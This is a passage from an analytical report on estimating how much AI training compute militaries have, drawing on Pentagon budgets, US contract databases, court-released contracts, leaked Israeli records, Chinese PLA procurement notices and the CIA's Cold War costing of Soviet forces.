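| Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 6.1 × 10²⁷ |

The $33,000 figure is about what Nvidia's cost per gigawatt implies, and the $15,000 figure is based on the assumption that the Pentagon buys a year later and gets better chips for its money. Treating the whole sum as hardware spending, as RIA Novosti mistakenly did, raises the central estimate by two-thirds.

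With the central inputs, the AI Arsenal would have slightly less computing power than the 818,000 H100-equivalents Epoch AI attributes to Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. In 90 days, it could perform nearly twice the computation used to train Grok 4. With the low inputs, it could perform about a twentieth of that computation in the same period. The high estimate is hard to believe for any single model, because one training run would have to use all the chips at once and the Pentagon plans to spread them over several sites.

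Changing one input at a time, with the others at their central values, shows where the uncertainty comes from:

| Input | Range | Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on computing hardware | 50–70% | 7.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 |
| Installed cost per H100-equivalent | $33,000–$15,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 |
| Utilization | 15–40% | 4.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 |
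| Share of time spent on training | 5–100% | 9.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 20 |

The share of time spent on training affects the estimate far more than any other input. The other three inputs together account for a factor of about 8. The training share could also be lower than 5 percent, because a military that only wanted to run commercial models on secret data would do no training, however many chips it bought.

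No spending record contains this share because the state pays the same amount however the chips are used. An invoice for 10,000 servers is identical whether they train models or answer analysts' questions, and a cloud company that rents out chips by the hour charges the same rate for both. The operators decide what to run after the money is spent, and they can change it daily. Denain and Wu could calculate their ratios for the two Chinese companies only because both companies had listed R&D computing separately when they went public. Even then, Denain and Wu had to estimate the computing used in the final runs from the published models. A defense ministry has no reason to publish such a breakdown.

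### How well money predicts chips

The first step of the calculation is in better shape, and OpenAI offers a test of it. The company rents nearly all its chips and has also disclosed how much electric power they use, so Epoch AI could estimate the size of its fleet in two ways. For rented chips the formula is simpler, because the rent already includes the building:

chips = yearly spending ÷ (rental price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

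For the end of 2025, the estimate based on spending was 1.64 million H100-equivalents and the estimate based on power was 1.74 million, a difference of 6 percent. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

Spending appears to be a less reliable guide to Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an OpenAI memo to investors put its power capacity at about 75 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons, including Anthropic's cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, growth late in the year and differences in accounting. Someone who applied OpenAI's prices to Anthropic's bill could have underestimated its capacity by almost half, even though the company's spending and suppliers are fairly well known.

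### Errors peculiar to military buyers

Secure buildings cost more than ordinary ones, but neither the budget books nor DefenseScoop's report on them gives the difference. Even if construction cost $24 billion per gigawatt, twice Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion, hardware's share would fall from 68 to 52 percent and the same budget would buy only 24 percent fewer chips.

The timing of purchases can matter more, because the Pentagon may spend the money over several years and each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the Pentagon spent the central case's $17.7 billion in three equal yearly parts and that trend held for the whole installed system, it would end up with 57 percent more computing power than if it had bought everything in the first year. But only about a fifth of that total would be running at first.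 Performance per dollar has also improved unevenly, barely rising from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

The verifier can reduce this error by converting money into electric power first. Epoch AI found that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time, and most of the improvement in computing per dollar comes from more computing per watt. On the central inputs, the $29.5 billion would buy about 680 megawatts of IT power almost regardless of when the Pentagon spends it. The verifier can then choose the chip generation once there is evidence of the delivery date. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rule of thumb of about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which would give about 680,000 here.

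The power figure also helps interpret the $12.3 billion in operating money that the Pentagon requested alongside the AI Arsenal. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, 680 megawatts would cost about $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over five years. Even if secure sites cost twice as much to operate, much of the $12.3 billion must be for something else, perhaps rented capacity.

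Bundled contracts are the hardest to convert, because without a unit price a verifier can calculate only a ceiling on compute. OpenAI's 2025 award was worth $200 million. If all of it had gone to renting H100s at $2 an hour, a price within the range Denain and Wu use, it would have paid for 100 million chip-hours. At 30 percent utilization, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. The Pentagon committed only 1 percent of the money at signing, so the real figure is probably far lower and may be zero. Even at the ceiling, this award alone could not have paid for a model on Grok 4's scale.

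### The CIA's costing of Soviet forces

During the Cold War, few intelligence analysts believed the official Soviet defense budget. The CIA instead estimated Soviet spending from what the money had bought, the reverse of starting with a budget and estimating the hardware. Its analysts counted Soviet tanks, ships, missiles and troops, multiplied each item by an estimated price and added up the results. They did this in dollars to compare the Soviet effort with the American one, and in rubles to see how much of the Soviet economy it consumed.

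The ruble and dollar figures were hard to reconcile. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), prepared for the agency's director, put Soviet military and space spending that year at 20.4 billion rubles, equivalent to about $56 billion. By the dollar figure, the Soviet Union was supporting a military effort roughly as large as the American one, excluding the Vietnam War, with an economy less than half the size. Defense's share of gross national product (GNP) should therefore have been about twice as high in the Soviet Union as in the United States, but the ruble estimates put the two shares at about the same level. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* called this the "GNP paradox". One explanation was that Soviet arms factories were unusually efficient.

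In 1976 the CIA gave up that explanation. New evidence about what the Soviet military actually paid led it to roughly double its ruble estimates, and its estimate of military spending rose from 6–8 percent of GNP to 11–13 percent. The CIA's later *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* put spending in 1967 at 35 to 40 billion rubles, compared with the 20.4 billion in Helms's notes (the two figures differ somewhat in scope and price base). The agency's count of Soviet forces hardly changed, and most of the revision came from its estimates of prices.

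The same mistake leads anyone who starts with spending to overestimate the hardware. If the CIA had obtained the true ruble budget in 1970 and divided it by its own price list, it would have concluded that the Soviet Union had about twice as many weapons as it really had. A verifier who divides a military AI budget by a commercial price that is half of what the ministry pays will likewise estimate twice as many chips as the ministry bought. The verifier also has to find out whether the chips are used for training, since they add nothing to training compute until they are. The CIA mostly didn't face this problem, because a tank is a military capability as soon as the army has it.

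Analysts estimating China's compute from its spending would also need two price lists, as the CIA did. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts data center construction in China at about $6 million per megawatt, half Epoch AI's figure for the US. But Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for China under US export controls, gave less than a fifth of the GB200's performance per dollar in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. Using American prices would therefore overstate the cost of Chinese data center construction, and could overstate the computing performance a Chinese chip budget buys by several times.

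Critics disagreed about whether the CIA's estimates were too low or too high. Some Pentagon officials thought even the revised burden was too low, and William T. Lee, a former CIA analyst, derived higher and faster-growing spending from the Soviet Union's own economic statistics. The economist Franklyn Holzman argued that the dollar comparisons exaggerated the Soviet effort, partly because they priced conscripts at the wages of American volunteers. Those comparisons were politically powerful. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put the Soviet effort in 1976 about a third above American spending, but that figure was the cost of reproducing the Soviet forces at American prices, not the amount Moscow spent.

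The agency was also slow to notice changes. Its assessment of 1967–77 described steady growth of 4 to 5 percent a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that years later the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that a slowdown had begun in 1974, and put military spending at 15 to 17 percent of GNP by the early 1980s. Defenders such as Noel Firth and James Noren, two former CIA analysts who wrote a history of the estimates, argued that the agency had counted the forces well and that the prices were the weak point. They seem to be right about the 1976 revision, which is a good reason for a verifier who can get both a chip count and a budget to trust the chip count more.

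## Contract records, lawsuits and leaks in the United States and allied countries

A contract record is more direct evidence of chIps than a budget is, because it names a supplier and shows how much money the government has committed. But the US contract databases have no field for chips or computing time, so a verifier has to guess at prices to estimate the number of chips. The databases also leave out classified contracts. Lawsuits and leaks have revealed some of the missing information, mostly about how armed forces use AI and very little about training.

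### Searching the US databases

Contracting officers report their awards to the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), including about $755 billion in obligations for fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency*. Much of this data also goes to USAspending.gov, the free public site for federal spending. FPDS used to have its own search site, which required no account. In late February 2026, that site began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov, the government's contracting portal, where they have to log in to see contract details (Poulson, *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*). Anonymous access had already disappeared briefly in January 2025 (Poulson, 2025, *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access*).

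A USAspending entry gives the supplier, the agency, the date, the place of work, a short description, and codes for the industry and the type of product or service, according to *About the Data* (2025), the site's guide. The three amounts are easy to confuse. *PGI 204.606 Reporting data*, part of the Pentagon's instructions to its contracting officers, defines "Action Obligation" as the money the government has committed. "Base and All Options Value" is the most the contract could be worth, including options the government may never use. A third field covers the base contract plus the options used so far.

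Searching contract records by supplier and product code is a better way to find a military training cluster than searching for the words "artificial intelligence". The product codes distinguish computing hardware from computing rented as a service. The list of suppliers should include resellers, because agencies often buy servers and cloud services through them. An order placed under a larger contract carries that contract's number, so one relevant order can lead to others under the same contract.

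USAspending can also link an award to the Treasury account that pays for it. Both procurement lines in the Pentagon's $46 billion AI infrastructure request are in the Procurement, Defense-Wide account (code 97-0300). If Congress grants the money through that account, a large server order charged to it would be a good lead. The link is less useful if Congress grants money for a broad purpose, as it did in the 2025 reconciliation law.

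Civilian contracts generally appear in the public records within five days, but military ones appear only after 90 days. On October 7, 2026, for example, the public could not look up Pentagon contracts signed after about July 9. The delay hardly matters for an annual estimate, but it is a serious problem for detecting a training run in progress, because a 90-day run that started when the contract was signed would be over by the time the entry appeared.

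Classified contracts don't appear in USAspending. The Pentagon's instructions exclude "contracts, agreements, or orders that are themselves classified", so an unclassified contract for secret work should still be in the data, perhaps with a vague description. Some bodies don't report to USAspending at all, including the Intelligence Community Management Account, which funds the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

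### Other transaction agreements and subcontracts

The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were other transaction agreements, a type of agreement that has mostly been missing from USAspending. The 2006 law behind the site doesn't mention them. The Treasury took this to mean that agencies shouldn't report them, while the White House budget office told agencies to go by the type of funding each agreement most resembled. In *Federal Information Transparency*, Arkin (2026) testified to the Senate for GAO that the Pentagon had reported $77.5 billion of these agreements in SAM.gov for fiscal 2021 to 2025 that were not on USAspending. According to GAO, the Pentagon obligated more than $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal 2024.

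A public award can still go unnoticed. Almost nobody wrote about OpenAI's $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, until Poulson did in March 2026. The agreement was worth more than the roughly $2 million the Pentagon had obligated under OpenAI's much better-known award.

The Cyber Command agreement was for "AI platform training", which could easily mean teaching staff to use the software, so the training compute it bought may be zero. If it meant training a model, and all the money went on renting H100s at $2 an hour each, the total would be 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30 percent utilization, about 300 times the fine-tuning run in the first section's example.

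The House passed the Stop Secret Spending Act on July 20, 2026, and Senator Joni Ernst's office announced its final passage in *Senate Unanimously Passes Ernst’s Bipartisan Stop Secret Spending Act*. The president signed it into law on September 11 (*President signs four bills on spending transparency, disaster taxes and memorials*, 2026). The text in the Congressional Record (2026) gives the Treasury three years to feed data on other transaction agreements automatically into USAspending. If the feed isn't working after one year, the Treasury must publish a list describing all such agreements from the previous fiscal year.

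The act also requires an annual report on the total value of awards missing from the site and the reasons for their absence, such as classification. It doesn't clearly require a separate amount for each reason, so the public may get one figure that combines classified contracts with court and congressional spending. Even a separate total for classified awards would combine any AI computing with other purchases, such as satellites and translators.

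Subcontracts matter because the company that signs with the government may not own the chips. CoreWeave, for example, is building a classified cloud with Leidos but could appear in the contract data only as a subcontractor, or not at all. A main contractor has to report any subcontract of $30,000 or more by the end of the following month, but many don't. GAO estimated that about 70 percent of the second-phase awards in two small-business research programs involved a subcontractor or consultant, but it found subaward information on USAspending for only 10 percent of the awards it reviewed. Contractors have also often entered the same subcontract repeatedly, and Arkin cited one subaward listed at $1 quintillion. Poulson reported that the official data still contained two false $1 subawards to OpenAI, which a security researcher had inserted to expose a weakness.

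| Type of award | USAspending | SAM.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified military contract | Yes, after 90 days | Yes, after 90 days |
| Unclassified other transaction agreement | Often missing; automatic feed due by September 2029 | Yes, with a login |
| Direct subcontract of $30,000 or more | If the main contractor reports it | If the main contractor reports it |
| Subcontract further down the chain | No | No |
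| Classified contract, agreement or order | No | No |

### Three counts of AI contracts

The best-known attempt to add up federal AI contracts is a series from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. For the latest count, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched a commercial database of federal contracts for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

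| Count | Effective dates | Contracts | Obligated | Potential value | Defense share of potential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 76% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 95% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 98.9% |

The totals somewhat overstate the growth because the 2024 count covers about 20 months and the 2026 count about 30. Total obligations differ by a factor of nearly eleven, while obligations per year rose by a factor of seven, from about $400 million to $2.9 billion. The article also gives the Defense Department 657 contracts in the 2024 count, more than the 489 for the whole government, and doesn't explain the inconsistency.

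In the 2024 count, the government had obligated 15 percent of the potential value, and by 2026 the share was 8 percent. Most of the potential value is in contracts that set terms and a ceiling and leave purchases to later orders. The Pentagon doesn't obligate money on such a contract itself, so the contract's entry can show a potential value of $1 billion and an obligation of zero. The money appears in separate entries for each order. If those entries describe the work as "software support", a keyword search will count the billion-dollar ceiling and miss all the money spent under it.

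Adding up contract ceilings can also count the same money more than once. Suppose ten companies win places on a program with a $1 billion limit, and each could receive all of it. Their contracts add up to $10 billion, but the government can spend only $1 billion. Denford and colleagues don't say whether they corrected for such overlaps. The $7.2 billion is therefore a much better starting point for estimating compute, though it too covers only contracts with "AI" in the description.

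Few of those contracts seem to be for hardware. According to Denford and colleagues, two industry codes, one for professional and technical services and one for information services, account for 98 percent of federal AI spending, though many contracts had no code yet. A company that sold servers would normally have a manufacturing or wholesale code. Denford and colleagues also say that the contracts don't show how much of the money goes to data centers. The counts show that the Pentagon dominates federal AI buying, but they can't be converted into a number of chips.

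### Cloud contracts and AI as a service

The Pentagon's main cloud contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, whose name doesn't mention AI. It was awarded in December 2022 to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion, and runs until 2028. Military offices can order services at every level of secrecy from any of the four companies. At $2 an hour per chip, the full $9 billion would rent about 93,000 H100s continuously from the award until mid-2028. The real number could be a small fraction of that, since offices also buy storage, databases and ordinary processors. Even the full text of an order might not give a number of chips, because the order may only put money into an account that users draw on as they go.

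The intelligence agencies have a similar arrangement, but even less about it is public. In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle for its Commercial Cloud Enterprise, a contract that could reportedly be worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. The orders under it are secret. Some public information about other intelligence cloud contracts comes from suppliers' challenges to contract awards. IBM's 2013 challenge to a $600 million CIA award to Amazon led to a published ruling, and Microsoft's 2021 protest revealed an NSA award to Amazon worth up to $10 billion.

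The supplier's itemized bill is far more useful than the contract. Cloud companies charge by type of machine and hours of use, so a monthly bill would normally show how many hours the customer rented AI chips. These bills aren't in any public database, but someone with the right clearance could use them to make a good estimate of computing capacity, though not of how much was used for training.

When an agency buys a finished AI service, the bill may not list computing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases in depth at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that most of the 44 contracts and agreements behind them were for services. Officials at all five agencies it interviewed said that AI costs were hard to understand. Agencies also sometimes get AI they didn't ask for. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government,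 got a chatbot with its maintenance software because the supplier offered one. A search for AI contracts could easily miss that purchase.

Prices for such services may have little relation to the amount of computing used. One supplier asked the Army for about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license targeting software for a new combat vehicle. The Army rejected the offer, which would have come to more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet. A verifier who found such a contract and divided the fleet's annual fee by the price of renting an H100 for a year would have estimated about 28,500 chips running all year. The software would more likely have run on a processor in each vehicle, and the fee would have paid for the right to use the software.

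Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin, which is building shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that buyers often consider only the cost of training a model and overlook the infrastructure it needs afterwards. The initial contract can therefore be a poor guide to how much computing a program eventually uses. Most of that computing may be for running the model and may appear on another organization's cloud bill.

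Usage-based pricing can be more informative. The General Services Administration chose to pay by usage for a chatbot platform it offers to other agencies. If a bill for such a service lists the tokens processed, a verifier can estimate the inference compute using the rule of two operations per parameter per token. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The supplier would still have to disclose the model's size, which leading AI companies rarely do.

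GAO picked the Pentagon cases in its sample from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, but its report is about how agencies buy AI and doesn't add up how much computing they bought.

### What The Intercept's lawsuit produced

Biddle's September 2026 article on the contract papers from The Intercept's lawsuit describes much of the work the four AI companies agreed to do, but gives no number of chips, hours of computing or price for either. The papers appeared about 14 months after the original awards, a long delay given that a new generation of chips arrives roughly every year.

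All four agreements contain the most relevant passage, which says that cooperation should allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Pentagon could also give the companies test data based on military tasks, briefings on its operations, and its plans for adopting AI. This could lead to a special military model, but a company could also use the feedback to improve its next general model and pay for the training itself. That training run wouldn't count as military under the definition used here, even though the military had influenced it.

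Later versions of the contracts added items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's February 27, 2026 amendment, which covers classified networks, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including with combatant commands. Its section on system oversight is entirely blacked out. When Biddle wrote, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

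Corporate confidentiality may be harder to overcome than military secrecy for anyone trying to estimate compute. US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, which can include unit prices and quantities, even when a contract contains no military secrets. A request for one total, such as the chip-hours billed under an award, might be more likely to succeed than a request for the price list, because the total would reveal less about what the company charges. Even a successful request could take a year or more.

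### The reported shortage of Grace Blackwell chips

In May 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the story, under the title *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Current and former officials said the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips and the facilities to run them, but Congress still had to approve it. The administration was also moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner.

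The officials said that the shortage had kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified clouds, which run mainly on Amazon's networks. In earlier years, the agencies hadn't budgeted enough for facilities with the liquid cooling and large amounts of electricity that the new chips need. New money couldn't fix this quickly, because classified data centers are physically separate from commercial ones and suppliers can't simply convert a commercial site.

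Under the central assumptions used earlier for the AI Arsenal, $9 billion would buy about 245,000 H100-equivalents and the buildings to house them. But only part of the request is for Grace Blackwell infrastructure, and it isn't clear whether the $9 billion overlaps with the Pentagon's $46 billion request. The story gives no figure for the chips the agencies already had.

The story is fairly good evidence that a shortage exists, but poor evidence of its size. The reporters spoke to several officials, who gave specific sums and a plausible technical explanation. The White House complained about leaks and "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but didn't deny any particular figure. But the officials were anonymous, and people who want Congress to approve $9 billion have a reason to make the shortage sound serious. The one expert quoted by name on the agencies' needs, former NSA chief data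 scientist Vinh Nguyen, spoke only in general terms. The agencies and the AI companies declined to comment, and the story cites no documents.

The agencies lacked one recent type of chip in one type of facility, which doesn't show that they had little computing overall. Anthropic's Mythos model could run on the previous generation of chips, which is partly why the White House allowed the NSA to keep using it. The officials described trouble with testing and running finished models, so the story is weak evidence about training. At most, it makes it less likely that these agencies were secretly training very large models on Grace Blackwell chips in their Amazon clouds in early 2026.

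### Leaked Israeli records and a French announcement

Leaks about the Israeli military include information about actual use, which US contract data lacks. In January 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported on leaked documents from Israel's defense ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. The military's monthly use of AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, was 64 times higher in March 2024 than in September 2023, the month before the Gaza war began. The following month the Associated Press, also using internal company information, reported an increase of nearly 200 times over a slightly different period. It also described Microsoft's three-year, $133 million contract with the defense ministry, which began in 2021.

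The growth rates don't show how much computing the military used, because the starting amount isn't given. If the military had used the equivalent of one chip before the war, a 64-fold increase would bring it to 64 chips, and if it had used a hundred, to 6,400. The $133 million can't be used to work out the amount either, because a cloud contract of that kind also covers storage and other services. The documents also showed heavy use of translation and speech recognition, which are inference rather than training.

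Later events made it more likely that the leaks were genuine. In August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft reviewed the claims and said in September that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It then cut off some services to a unit of the defense ministry. Confirmation from a supplier that can see its customer's consumption is about the best corroboration an outsider can get.

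There is also a case of actual training. In March 2025 the three outlets reported that Unit 8200 had been building a language model from intercepted Arabic communications, using roughly 100 billion words. This account relied on interviews and a public talk by a former intelligence technologist, and it gave no figure for compute. A rough calculation shows why a contract search would probably never find such a run. Suppose the words came to 150 billion tokens and the model had 70 billion parameters. Training would take about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 44,000 hours on H100s at 40 percent utilization. At $2 an hour, that would cost less than $90,000, under a thousandth of the value of the Microsoft contract. (The model's size here is a guess, and the unit may have used its own machines.)

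France announced its classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, in advance. In 2024 the armed forces ministry chose the telecoms company Orange and the US manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise to supply it. The minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said it would be the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe and would not be connected to the internet. The ministry inaugurated it in September 2025 at Mont-Valérien, a military site just outside Paris.

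So the French public knows where the machine is, who supplied it and what it is for, while the data and the models stay secret. A verifier can skip most of the work of tracing money to a working cluster and focus on how the military uses it, which is still largely unknown. A machine with only 1,000 H100-equivalents, running all year at 40 percent utilization, could perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the first section's example from scratch, but it could also spend the year running models that are already trained. The announcement of one machine doesn't rule out others, including chips that the armed forces or intelligence services rent.

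### When no record turns up

The value of a failed search depends on how likely the purchase would have been to leave a public record. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a ministry has bought a large cluster. If the contract would be unclassified and have a 90 percent chance of appearing in the databases, a thorough search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a purchase to about 9 percent. If the contract would be classified and have only a 5 percent chance of leaving a public trace, the same search lowers it to about 49 percent. These probabilities are invented, but the large difference between the two cases is realistic for the United States.

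A missing record is decent evidence against a specific claim about an unclassified deal, provided the search includes other transaction agreements and allows for the 90-day delay. If a company says it won a $500 million unclassified contract for military servers a year ago and SAM.gov has no record of it, the claim is probably wrong, or the contract is in a reseller's name. If a cleared auditor has a copy of an unclassified contract that is missing from the database, the agency has failed to report it.

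A missing record can't prove that a state has no secret cluster or has trained no military models. The computing may be under a classified order or inside a general cloud account, or it may cost too little to notice, as the Israeli model could have. Searching more public sources helps less than it seems to, because they often omit the same records. An order's classification keeps it out of USAspending and SAM.gov and lets the government withhold it from a freedom of information release, so finding nothing in all three is little more evidence than finding nothing in one.

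## What Chinese military procurement notices show

China publishes very little about how it divides its defence budget, but its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertise thousands of purchases online every year. Hundreds of these notices name a particular AI chip, which US contract databases have no field for. Most orders of known size are for a few servers at most. The largest that researchers have made public is for a computing cluster worth about $55 million, which could perhaps train a good model, but not one nearly as large as the biggest commercial models.

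### How the PLA publishes its purchases

The PLA opened a website for weapons procurement in January 2015, partly to help private companies enter the defence market. IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent* reported that the site would carry procurement notices, policies and lists of companies, and would add new purchasing information on the first working day of each January and July. Defense Mirror's *China Unveils Military Weapon Procurement Website* reported that companies and military purchasing departments could register for further information.

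A single purchase can produce several notices. A unit may announce that it intends to buy something, then invite bids or ask for quotations. Researchers usually call all of these requests for proposals. The buyer may later publish an award notice, which names the winning bidder or announces a purchase from a single supplier without competition. Award notices also describe the product, and about three-quarters of those that mention AI give the price. Requests tend to have more technical detail, sometimes including the chip model and the software it must run, but the purchase may never go ahead. Neither kind of notice records whether the machines were delivered or how they were used.

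The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, is the best-known collector of these notices. CSET's *Silicon Twist* covers purchases from 2020. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) counts AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studies requests from the same two years.

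WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, studied a longer period and announced the results in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, looked at universities and research institutes instead of the PLA itself and published its count in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (July 2026).

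| Study | Records and period | What the researchers searched for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, *Silicon Twist* | 66,000 purchase records from 2020 | Contracts for identifiable AI chips | 24 contracts for 97 chips |
| McFaul and colleagues | PLA award notices, January 2023 to December 2024 | AI-related goods and services, by keyword and language model | 2,857 awards; $535.5 million across the 2,090 with a price |
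| Probasco and colleagues | PLA requests for proposals, January 2023 to December 2024 | The same, by a similar method | More than 9,000 requests, many with small budgets; no count of chips |
| WireScreen | More than 3,800 military and government records, 2019 to 2025 | High-end chips and computing | More than 540 records naming a chip model |
| C4ADS | Procurement contracts, July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026 | Restricted US-designed chips bought by universities and research institutes | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million |

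These are small parts of a much larger body of records. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) reports that the company alone holds more than 850,000 PLA procurement records from 2020 onward. Datenna flagged 1,617 tenders by searching for two Chinese words, which it translates as "smart" and "intelligence". Probasco and colleagues used a much longer list of words and found more than five times as many requests in a shorter period, so a count of AI notices depends heavily on the search terms.

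The CSET awards study could also miss the purchases that matter most for training. McFaul and colleagues first searched for notices containing any of several hundred terms, including "graphics processor", "cluster" and "model training", but not "data center" or "computing power". They then classified each notice in two ways, by keywords in its title and with a language model, and a person settled any disagreements. The title words that counted against a notice included "construction", "equipment" and "electricity". These are reasonable words for excluding hospital wards and canteens, but a contract to build a computing center would probably have them in its title too.

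### Notices that are secret, missing or hard to reach

None of these studies includes classified contracts, which China handles separately, in part through approved agencies that run the bidding. South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets* described one such agency, China Far East International Tendering, which was among the ten largest for classified military projects in 2017. The PLA awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts in roughly the same months of 2020 that CSET's 24 chip contracts came from, and any of them could have been for AI hardware.

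Public notices can also vanish. Probasco and colleagues write that the requests they studied are no longer online, and they leave out references to individual documents, partly for that reason and partly because the documents are sensitive. It isn't clear whether the PLA took the notices down deliberately or they simply expired. McFaul and colleagues are missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so they could compare only the later months of the two years. They counted 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. (That is an increase of 20 percent, although they give it as 16.)

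More than half of Chinese government websites don't open from abroad. Deliberate blocking seems to explain some of these failures, and poor network connections most of the rest. The collectors deal with this by copying notices as soon as they appear, but outsiders then depend on those copies. C4ADS offers its documents on request, and CSET invites questions about its sources. WireScreen's full report, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), is available only to people who ask for access. A state that wanted to cite a notice in a treaty dispute would need its own dated copy, since the other side could deny that the notice had ever existed.

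The PLA and its suppliers also have more reason to hide purchases of American chips than they once did. In 2020 a Chinese supplier had little reason to leave an American chip's name out of a notice. CSET found that probably none of the 97 chips would have needed an export license, and none of the seven suppliers it identified was on a US export blacklist. The United States banned sales of Nvidia's A100 to China in October 2022. WireScreen has since found military buyers asking for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Inspur, so that the order looks like a domestic purchase. A fall in notices naming Nvidia could therefore mean either that the PLA was buying fewer Nvidia chips or that it had become more careful about naming them.

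### How much training the visible orders could support

The C4ADS count is the easiest to convert into training compute because it gives a number of chips. Using the formula from the earlier section on spending, and generously treating all 56 chips as H100s running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days:

56 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 3,000 times as much. The 56 chips would need about 700 years to do that much computation. Their real capacity is lower than this estimate assumes, because some of the chips are A100s, which have about a third of an H100's speed, and the buyers are spread over at least six cities.

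It is also unclear whether much of this computing is military. In one of the C4ADS examples, a state-owned telecommunications institute ordered four A100s for a communications management platform. In another, Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards to help control a container terminal remotely, though C4ADS notes that the university had not yet awarded the contract. The C4ADS count is better evidence about evasion of US export controls than about military training, although C4ADS points out that many of the buyers have ties to the defence industry, which is a good reason to look into them.

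The CSET studies show a similar pattern of small purchases. The 97 chips from 2020 included field-programmable gate arrays, which engineers can reconfigure for particular tasks and armed forces also use in radar and communications. The 2,090 priced awards from 2023 and 2024 average about $256,000. At $38,000 per installed H100, the average award would buy six or seven chips, fewer than the eight in a standard Nvidia server.

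The total value of the awards also puts a rough ceiling on how much computing the PLA could have bought with them. The awards with published prices total $535.5 million. If the other awards were worth the same on average, and the PLA had spent all the money on AI chips at the lower price of $22,000 per H100-equivalent, it would have bought about 33,000 H100-equivalents. If they all worked on one model for 90 days, they could perform about a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4. But the awards also paid for drones, robots, virtual reality equipment and data processing, so the PLA must have got far less computing from them than this.

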